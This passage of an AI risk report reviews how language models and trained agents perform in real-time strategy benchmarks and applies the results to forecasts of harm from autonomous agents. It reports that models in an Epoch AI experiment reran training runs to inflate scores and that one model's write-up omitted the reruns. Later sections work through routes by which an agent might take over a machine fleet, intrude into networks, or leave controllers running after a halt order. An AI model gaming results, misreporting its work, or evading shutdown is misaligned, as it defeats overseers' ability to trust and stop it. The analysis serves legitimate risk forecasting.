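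Some trained skills still worked when the opponent changed. Three Stalkers can beat five Zealots only by kiting, so QMIX and MAPPO had to learn to kite even against the original script. Each still won more than half of its battles on that map against the new scripts. Both did worse in the easier battle against three Zealots, where simply attacking had been enough in training.

In JEV-Star's logs, Jev rarely kited, or backed away between attacks. When a unit's weapon was ready and an enemy was in range, Jev nearly always attacked, which is usually sensible. But Ma and colleagues found 930 decisions in which the unit's weapon was recharging, enemies were close and the unit could have moved away. Jev chose to attack in 794 of them and to move away in only 63.

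The medics' problem also occurred. The game rejected 500 healing orders because another unit was already healing the same soldier. In 378 later decisions, Jev could choose a rejected target again, and it did so 243 times despite having an alternative. Shared vision couldn't prevent this because Jev chose for all the units at once, without basing any choice on the others. A commander needs some way to coordinate the choices, such as making them one after another or reserving each target in code.

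A program written in advance could easily include such a reservation. *SMAC-R1* (2024) trains a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write decision trees for SMAC's battles.

### Battles that require a trick

Success in most SMAC battles depends on moving and shooting well, which may favor trained networks. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) built *HLSMAC*, a set of 12 StarCraft II battles in which a clever plan should matter more. Each is based on one of the Thirty-Six Stratagems, a classical Chinese collection of military tricks.

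In "Besiege Wei to Rescue Zhao", 14 enemy units attack the player's base while the player's 7 Zealots are too far away to defend it. The Zealots should attack the enemy's base instead. The enemy then abandons its attack and returns, with its fast vehicles arriving before its infantry, so the Zealots can defeat them one group at a time.

Hong and colleagues tested four language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with three levels of help. The models won only 3 of 432 trials, even though they knew the stratagems from their training data. At the highest level of help, the prompt included the intended solution, and the models still won only 1 of 144 trials.

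The failures were mostly in execution. In one battle, the player must open a gate made of supply depots that sink into the ground, let the enemy in, and close it again. GPT-5 repeatedly opened and closed the gate without trapping any enemy units. In another battle, Gemini 2.5 Pro launched a diversion and the real attack at the same time, so the diversion could not draw the enemy away before the attack.

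Hong and colleagues suggest that the harness, *LLM-PySC2*, may have caused some of these failures, because it loses information when it turns the game into text and the text into actions. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

Trained agents also struggled. Across 21 algorithms, nearly 80% of algorithm-battle pairings produced no wins, and in three battles no algorithm won a game. The best algorithm, dTAPE, won at least 82% of its games in each of five battles, including 97% in "Besiege Wei to Rescue Zhao". But a win doesn't show that an agent has understood the stratagem. The algorithm RIIT won 93% of its games in one battle, and replays show that it didn't use the intended trick.

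### Playing with allies in RTSGameBench

The battles described so far all give the player a fixed army or a small force. *RTSGameBench* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) tests models on whole games of Beyond All Reason, an open-source strategy game in which a player can command up to 2,000 units. The engine handles details such as finding a path or choosing a target within range, while the model decides what to build, how to group its forces and where to send them.

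The model receives an overview map, up to four closer views and a written summary of the game. Fog of war applies as usual. The game runs for one minute between decisions and pauses while the model computes each one. The model always controls one player, and the built-in AI controls all the others, including allies. Kim and colleagues had each model play 30 games at each of three difficulty levels, and people played ten games through the same interface.

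The eight models played in four match-ups: a duel, two against two, three against four with the model on the smaller team, and a four-player free-for-all. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the best or tied for best in all four. The last column shows how often the built-in AI would win in the model's place if all players were equally strong and every game had a winner.

| Match-up | Gemini 3.7 Flash, levels 1 / 2 / 3 | People, levels 1 / 2 / 3 | Built-in AI in the same place |
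|---|---|---|---|
| Duel | 100% / 43% / 30% | 100% / 100% / 100% | 50% |
| Two against two | 83% / 40% / 20% | 100% / 100% / 100% | 50% |
| Three against four | 17% / 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% / 80% | Below 50% |
| Free-for-all | 20% / 7% / 0% | 100% / 100% / 70% | 25% |

No model won more than 20% of its games in the three-against-four or free-for-all match-ups at any level, while people won at least 70% of theirs. Although ten games is a small sample, the gap is too large to be chance. Seven wins in ten games are compatible with a true win rate as low as 40%, while no wins in 30 games are compatible with a true win rate of at most 11%.

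As the last column shows, an average player wins only a quarter of free-for-all games, so Gemini's 20% at level 1 may be no worse than the built-in AI would manage. At level 3, however, Gemini was clearly worse. In the two-against-two games at that level, its ally would probably have been better off with another copy of the built-in AI as a teammate.

### Delay can't explain the gap

The game paused for every decision, so slow answers can't explain the gap between models and people. Faster hardware alone wouldn't close that gap, and in a live game any delay would widen it.

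The game pauses for each decision, which comes once per game minute. To test whether that is often enough, Kim and colleagues varied the interval in six scenarios at level 2. Longer intervals reduced the win rate, but shorter ones didn't raise it. People also won with the same interface, so the games can be won through it.

However, the results probably understate what the best models of late 2026 can do. Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra but not GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra, and Gemini 3.7 Flash, from Google's cheaper line, but not Gemini 4. They tested no Claude model. A stronger model may come much closer to human performance, but these results don't measure how much closer.

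Grok 4.6 is an example of how much the setup can affect a model's results. It hardly acted in Swerdlow's live Brood War games, but it won 73% of its level 1 duels in RTSGameBench, where the harness prompted it for a decision every game minute. The games and opponents differ, but this fits Swerdlow's view of what went wrong in Brood War.

### How much the harness contributes

Kim and colleagues' harness, RTSGameAgent, lets the model sort its army into groups and give each group a conditional plan. For example, a group can advance to a meeting point, attack the enemy base once it arrives, and go home if its average health falls too low. Code carries out these plans between the model's decisions. The harness also prompts the model early in an emergency, such as when the army suddenly loses at least 30% of its units. A written memory records earlier battles.

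To measure what each part contributes, they removed the parts in turn and played level 2 duels with Gemini 3.7 Flash:

| Version of the harness | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Complete | 43% |
| Without early decisions | 33% |
| Without memory | 20% |
| Without images | 20% |
| Without conditional plans | 13% |
| Without group control | 7% |

The model was the same throughout, so the harness accounts for the drop from 43% to 7%. With 30 games per version, those are 13 wins and 2 wins, a difference unlikely to be chance. But the ability to form groups may not matter as much as the last row suggests. Removing group control also removes the conditional plans and early decisions that depend on it, and removing the conditional plans alone cuts the win rate to 13%. The army's ability to respond to events between decisions seems to help most.

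Without group control, Gemini built units of about the same quality but destroyed far fewer enemies, so the harness mainly helped it use its army.

A comparison of whole harnesses supports the same conclusion. Kim and colleagues adapted three older StarCraft II harnesses to the new game and tested them with Gemini. At level 1, Gemini won 17% of its duels with the chain of summarization method, 43% with *LLM-PySC2*, 80% with SwarmBrain and 100% with RTSGameAgent. With RTSGameAgent, the other seven models won between 20% and 73% of their level 1 duels. The older harnesses were at some disadvantage because they were designed for another game. Still, the choice of harness seems to matter about as much as the choice among these eight models.

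### Is teamwork the weak point?

Kim and colleagues also designed five mini-games, each emphasizing one skill. Five experienced strategy players rated how much each mini-game required each skill, without knowing which one it was meant to emphasize. On average, they rated the intended skill highest for every mini-game.

| Mini-game | Gemini 3.7 Flash, levels 1 / 2 / 3 | People, levels 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|
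| Reach production targets within ten minutes | 93% / 67% / 20% | 100% / 100% / 60% |
| Defend several buildings against staggered attacks | 93% / 60% / 37% | 100% / 100% / 60% |
| Scout and destroy a fortified base | 90% / 47% / 20% | 100% / 100% / 70% |
| Fight alongside an ally | 100% / 40% / 13% or 23% | 100% / 80% / 70% |
| Prepare for attacks announced in advance | 77% / 43% / 13% | 100% / 80% / 60% |

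(Kim and colleagues give two different figures for the ally battle at level 3.)

In the ally battle, the model and a built-in AI fight two other built-in AIs for 30 seconds, with a decision every three seconds. The score $S$ combines the team's share of all damage dealt, $s_{dmg}$, with its share of the army strength that both sides keep up during the fight, $s_{AS}$:

$$S = 0.5\,s_{dmg} + 0.5\,s_{AS}$$

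The team wins if $S$ is above 0.5. Because the score covers the whole team, a model gains nothing by sacrificing its ally's units to save its own.

At level 3, the ally battle and the announced attacks show some of the largest gaps between models and people. Kim and colleagues suggest that collaboration and planning ahead may be common weaknesses of current models. But the evidence for a specific problem with collaboration is weak. At level 2, where both teams have equal budgets, Gemini was 40 points behind people both in the ally battle and in the defense of several buildings, where it had no ally. Each level has only ten human games, so small differences between these gaps mean little.

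The full games suggest that many of the losses have a simpler explanation, which is that the models' armies were too weak. In the three-against-four and free-for-all games at level 1, each of the four stronger models that Kim and colleagues analyzed had an army strength score of only about 0.3, where 0.5 means equal to the average of the other players. A score of 0.3 means an army less than half as strong as that average. A player with such a weak army will often lose however well it works with its allies, so the models may be failing as commanders before the games really test their teamwork.

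The allies are also scripts, like the partner in the Overcooked test. They can't explain their plans, ask for help or learn what their teammate tends to do. To work with them, a model has to predict a fixed pattern of behavior, which is only part of cooperation. A better test would have a separate language model control each player on a team, and compare teams that can exchange messages with teams that can't. A third version, in which one model commands all the team's forces, would show how much the team loses by dividing the decisions.

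## Using the results in forecasts of risk from autonomous agents

A result from a strategy game is evidence about real-world risk only if the harm in question also depends on deciding quickly. An autonomous agent, an AI system that pursues a goal without a person approving each step, could do serious damage in many ways, and many of them allow far more time for decisions than StarCraft II does. A forecaster therefore has to identify what limits the agent's decision time before considering how well models play the game.

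### Sorting routes to harm by their clock

A rough way to compare routes is to count the decisions that fit into them. If an agent has $T$ seconds before its opportunity closes and needs $L$ seconds per decision, the number of decisions it can make one after another is about

$$N = \frac{T}{L}$$

GPT-6 Astra took a median of 27.6 seconds to write each plan in JEV-Star, so it had time for about 28 plans in a game of 12 minutes and 48 seconds. In a test described below, the same model took a median of 42.6 hours to break into a simulated company network, which is enough time for more than 5,500 decisions at the same pace. An agent with thousands of decisions can keep trying new ideas after earlier ones fail, which it has little chance to do with only 28.

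The table sorts four routes this way. The times are rough judgments, not measurements.

| Route | What sets the pace | Time per decision | Relevance of live game results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Experiments that run for hours or days | Minutes or more | Low |
| Intrusion into a network that nobody is watching closely | Mostly the agent itself | As long as it likes | Low |
| Intrusion after the defenders have noticed | The defenders | Seconds to hours | Moderate |
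| Directing many machines in a physical contest | Moving objects and opponents | Seconds or less | High |

The two intrusion rows could describe the same attack at points an hour apart, so it is better to split a route into stages and judge separately how quickly the agent must act in each. The live game results apply to the stages in which someone or something other than the agent sets the pace, and provide very little evidence about the rest.

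Language models do much better at a strategy game without a clock. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that within six months the best models went from struggling with Slay the Spire, which is turn-based, to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. The game also has no armies to coordinate, so the lack of a clock isn't the only reason it is easier than Brood War. Still, a forecaster who judged models' strategic ability by their Brood War results would underestimate it.

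Physical contests resemble the live games most closely. Many units have to act at once, information is incomplete, and a few seconds of inactivity can lead to permanent losses. The resemblance is still loose, because real machines break down, their sensors are unreliable, and nobody can restart the contest after a bad opening. These difficulties would also hurt a purpose-trained agent, which learns in a simulator that never matches the world exactly.

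### Three views of what the gap means

One view is that the gap limits near-term risk. Any attempt to cause very large-scale harm would eventually provoke people to respond, putting the agent in a live contest against many opponents. General models do badly in such contests. In RTSGameBench, they lost to opponents that people beat, even though the game paused for the models. If an agent can't compete once people fight back, its skill in the earlier, slower stages may not be enough.

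Nobody seems to have published this argument in terms of latency, so this version is a reconstruction. The closest published argument is in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They expect AI to be transformative and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on capability. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar case in 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight Institute. They separated the invention of AI methods, their development into products and their adoption, and argued that each stage has its own speed limit, so large economic effects would take decades.

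These limits come from institutions and would remain even if models answered instantly. They also restrain some actors much more than others. In Kapoor and colleagues' medical example, AI speeds up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. A drug company has to wait for those trials, but someone breaking into a network doesn't need approval. Institutional limits are therefore better evidence that economic change will be slow than that there is little risk from misuse or from an agent acting against its owners' wishes. Kapoor and colleagues don't rely on these limits alone for safety. They also want society to become more resilient, and they call resilience the most neglected defense.

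A second view is that the gap matters little because the most serious risks don't depend on fast reactions. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, argues that the urgent danger is AI systems speeding up AI research. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, shares the concern and expects such a fast transition to go very badly. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Research lets a model think between experiments, so a model that can't play StarCraft could still take part in it. Setting the game results aside on these grounds is this report's inference from their argument.

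The remaining view is that the gap is temporary, because a model that isn't fast itself can call, write, or train a fast controller. JEV-Star and StarSkirmish are partial examples, but their developers present them as technical results, so the conclusion about risk is again this report's reconstruction. The best argument for this view is that a slow component need not make the whole system slow, just as a person who can't react in a hundredth of a second can build a machine that does.

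These views conflict less than they seem to, because each is mainly about a different row of the table. They differ most on whether a dangerous route can avoid fast stages altogether and how easily an agent can get a controller for the fast stages it can't avoid.

### A network intrusion with no one fighting back

The best recent evidence on a slow route comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI's hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the network has stronger security controls than AISI's earlier range, "The Last Ones", and that nobody planted a path through it for the models to find.

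*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a task in which each model started on a machine with network access but no credentials for the company's domains. It was given only an objective, which was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain. The models formed hypotheses about the defenses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools.

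GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the Wilson interval used earlier gives a true success rate of 76% or higher.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
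| Completed runs that succeeded | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 |

The headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives a much shorter time than the median, presumably from a single fast run. The median is the better figure for a forecast. The same family of models couldn't stop a simple attack in Brood War, so a low score in a live strategy game is no reason to expect a low score in a slow intrusion.

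GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. At 50 tokens a second, a single copy could write about 2.8 million in 15.4 hours, so most of the total was probably text the model read or reread. That much rereading would be ruinous in StarCraft II, but the Zero Energy run cost about $11 an hour with rereading included.

The range had automated protection on its computers but no security team, and neither people nor AI systems responded to the intrusion. Zorz lists other conditions that helped the models. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, a Windows protection for stored credentials was off, and a misconfigured router let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network. The network was also small and had no cloud services, unlike most organizations' networks.

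Someone who thinks the gap limits risk can fairly object that the range left out the part that resembles a live game. How much this weakens the result depends on how often real defenders force an intruder to work against a deadline. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes tests in which staff from the US cybersecurity agency CISA played the attackers at two infrastructure organizations. They gained deep control of both networks, and only one of the two security teams detected and contained the initial intrusion. Two organizations are a tiny sample, but they show that defenders can't count on imposing a deadline.

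Even an alert security team may respond more slowly than a game does. If people need ten minutes to respond to a warning, a model that takes 27.6 seconds per decision can make 21 decisions before they act. Latency would be a serious handicap mainly against automated defenses that respond within seconds. Repeating Zero Energy once with a live security team and once with automated defenses would measure this directly.

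### Research, where time to think was not enough

AI research is also slow, but the models have done much worse at it on their own. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarizes an experiment by Epoch AI in which each model had to invent a new method for training language models after their initial training. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The two main models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen this method. Each received 3,000 GPU-hours, or about four months on one graphics processor.

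Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain by a generous assessment, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared the methods at similar running times and excluded gains that came from violating the spirit of the task, the figure fell to 15%, and even that seems to come from copying older methods.

Having no deadline didn't help the models recognize that their ideas were poor. Both reran nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and their records show they knew this would inflate the results. Sol's write-up left out the reruns. More time would only have allowed more reruns, and a faster model would have reached the same result sooner.

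Newer models that had probably seen the human method in their training data did better but didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, by partly rebuilding the method. So the models seem to have difficulty carrying out an idea as well as coming up with one. The experiment covers only one innovation, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

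This evidence counts against the assumption that a slow clock is sufficient for success. It doesn't refute Cotra's concern, because her argument doesn't require models to do research alone. METR studied Anthropic's use of its own models and, according to Mowshowitz's summary, found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks most of the acceleration is probably due to AI doing research and development, but people at Anthropic could still be choosing the questions and checking the answers. In its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) calls the model a substantial step forward on verifiable tasks but thinks it is unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

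The doubling is therefore relevant to forecasts of how soon people and models working together will produce more dangerous models, while Epoch AI's result is relevant to forecasts of whether an agent could improve itself without anyone's help. For now, Epoch AI's result suggests that such self-improvement is difficult.

In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in August 2026, Kapoor and colleagues describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. They argue that tests limited to narrow, verifiable tasks can't show whether agents are close to automating research. How easy a task is to verify is separate from how quickly an agent must act. Zero Energy is slow and verifiable, and the newest models excel at it. They struggle to invent training methods, which is also slow but more open-ended. Models also struggle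 when playing StarCraft live, even though the result of a game is easy to verify.

How long the gap between language models and purpose-trained agents lasts depends partly on whether success can be checked automatically. A program can play thousands of games and learn from the results without a person judging any of them, as AlphaStar did. If a fast task has a clear measure of success and a good simulator, a language model could plausibly train a controller for it, although nobody has tested this properly. In a physical contest the outcome may be just as clear, but practice is slower and more expensive, and a simulator may leave out details that affect the result.

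### What METR's time horizon leaves out

Many forecasts use METR's time horizon to summarize what agents can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines it as the time people typically take to complete the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person two hours.

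The basic calculation fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time $t$:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $h$ is the horizon, and $\beta$ sets how sharply success declines as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance of success is one half. An 80% horizon, defined the same way, is shorter.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays The Information's account that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this task length is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year. Faisal adds that no model met the standard on work that requires judgment.

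The time horizons are less certain than their trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for errors in the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But if those times were systematically off by as much as people differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours.

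Equal steps on the scale may also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises as the time humans need for a task increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

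The formula uses the time a person takes to do a task, not the time the model takes, so the horizon doesn't measure whether a model can meet a deadline. A model that finished a week's work in an hour would have the same horizon as one that needed a month, if they succeeded equally often.

A model with a horizon of a week may still fail at tasks that take a person a few seconds. With $h$ at 40 hours and $\beta$ at 1, the formula gives a success rate above 99.9% for a one-minute task, but the formula describes software tasks that wait for the model. The horizon could grow tenfold next year without any improvement on GPT-6 Astra's low pass rate in *Gym-Anything-RT* at normal speed.

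### A companion measure

What is missing is a curve that shows success against the time allowed per decision. Let $S(d)$ be the share of a fixed set of tasks that a system completes when the world gives it $d$ seconds per decision, and let $S(\infty)$ be its share when the world waits. The proportion of its ability that survives the deadline is

$$R(d) = \frac{S(d)}{S(\infty)}$$

Aggarwal and Welleck's results for GPT-6 Astra already provide five points on such a curve, because slowing a game fourfold gives the model four times as long to make each decision.

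| Time per decision | Pass rate | Share of the paused pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9% | 12% |
| 4 times normal | 17% | 23% |
| 16 times normal | 48% | 64% |
| 64 times normal | 57% | 76% |
| Unlimited | 75% | 100% |

Astra reaches half of its paused pass rate when given between 4 and 16 times the normal time. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale gives about 10 times. One could call this point the model's half-success deadline and report it beside the time horizon. If the games normally demanded a decision every second, for example, the deadline would be about ten seconds. This is more useful for forecasts than a win rate because a forecaster can compare it with the time a real task allows.

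The paused score has to appear beside $R(d)$, because a weak model that fails equally often at every speed would have an excellent $R(d)$ and still be useless.

Each curve should be labeled with the harness, the reasoning effort and the hardware. Drawing two curves for each model would be especially informative, one for the model acting alone and one for the model when it is allowed to write or call a fast controller. If the second curve stayed nearly flat down to a tenth of a second, the model's own delay would no longer matter much for that kind of task.

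### One forecast, worked twice

Suppose a forecaster wants the probability that an agent trying to take over a large fleet of machines succeeds and then keeps using the fleet while people try to take it back. The agent has time to think in the first two stages, when it gains access to the control system and makes a workable plan, but not in the last, when it directs the machines while people respond.

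All probabilities here illustrate the calculation and are not estimates of any real risk. Each one assumes that the earlier stages succeeded.

| Stage | Clock | Model alone | Model with access to a fast controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain access | Slow | 50% | 50% |
| Make a workable plan | Slow | 80% | 80% |
| Direct the machines against a response | Fast | 2% | 13.2% |
| Whole route | | 0.8% | 5.3% |

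The 13.2% needs two further assumptions. The agent has a 40% chance of finding, writing or training a controller that suits the machines, and with such a controller it succeeds 30% of the time. Without one, it has the same 2% chance as before:

$$0.4 \times 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.02 = 0.132$$

Access to a controller makes the whole route six to seven times as likely, even with the same language model. A forecast based only on live play by models acting alone would not have included this increase.

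Once controllers are an option, progress in writing and training them deserves more attention than the model's own speed. If greater speed doubled the model's unaided chance from 2% to 4%, the forecast for the model alone would double to 1.6%, but the forecast with a controller would rise only from 5.3% to about 5.8%. Doubling the chance of obtaining a suitable controller, from 40% to 80%, would raise the forecast with a controller to 9.8%.

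That 40% is also the hardest number to support with evidence. StarSkirmish shows that models can write a working controller in an hour, but that the best human-written controllers still beat it easily. The figure could be much higher where the machines have built-in navigation and collision avoidance, because the agent then only has to supply goals, and much lower where the agent would need a simulator that doesn't exist.

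A forecaster should raise the 2% estimate if a general model without a controller wins a live series against an opponent of known strength, and the 40% estimate if a model, by itself, trains an agent that can compete with Pluto. Another tournament among slow language models should not change either estimate much.

The game results don't affect the forecast for some routes. If the harm is done as soon as the agent gains access, as when its goal is only to copy secret files, the forecast is 50% in both columns. A real forecast would also have to include the chance that an agent makes the attempt, which strategy games don't measure.

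### The defender's clock

Defenders also take time to respond. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's safety measures from training to release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the measures, explains that OpenAI can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

How much an agent can do in 35 seconds depends greatly on what makes its decisions. The table counts completed decisions, using the speeds given earlier for games.

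| Controller | Time per decision | Decisions in 35 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra writing plans in JEV-Star | 27.6 seconds | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra giving live orders in Brood War | 4.8 seconds per action | 7 |
| Jev in JEV-Star | 1 second at its fastest | 35 |
| OpenAI Five | 0.13 seconds | 262 |
| A program that acts on every frame of Brood War | 0.04 seconds | 840 |

Stopping a model's output within 35 seconds is fast if the model reasons at length. At 50 tokens a second, it could write 1,750 tokens in that time, which may not be enough to finish a single difficult decision. Running many copies would help less than one might expect, because a thousand copies could make a thousand decisions but would have hardly any chance to respond to each other's findings.

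Against a fast controller, 35 seconds is very long. OpenAI Five could fight a whole battle in that time.

The 35 seconds also start only when someone gives the order. The agent's total time is

$$T = t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + 35 \text{ seconds}$$

where $t_{\text{notice}}$ is the time until the defenders notice a problem and $t_{\text{decide}}$ is the time they take to order the halt. If these add up to an hour, GPT-6 Astra could make about 131 decisions at its JEV-Star pace instead of one. In an intrusion that lasts 15.4 hours, cutting the final delay from 35 seconds to one would make almost no difference, whereas noticing the intrusion in the first hour could stop it. OpenAI has automated this step for one kind of problem. According to 日本時事新聞, training takes place without a connection to the internet, and if monitoring detects that a model has reached it anyway, the system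 stops the job without waiting for an order.

Halting a model's output may not stop a controller. If the model has already started a program on another machine, that program can keep running after the output stops, just as a Brood War bot keeps playing without the model that wrote it. Keeping research models off the internet makes it harder for them to start such programs, but OpenAI's halt order can't stop a copy of a model that someone else is running. Defenders would therefore also need machines in the physical world to have a built-in stop that works in a fraction of a second.
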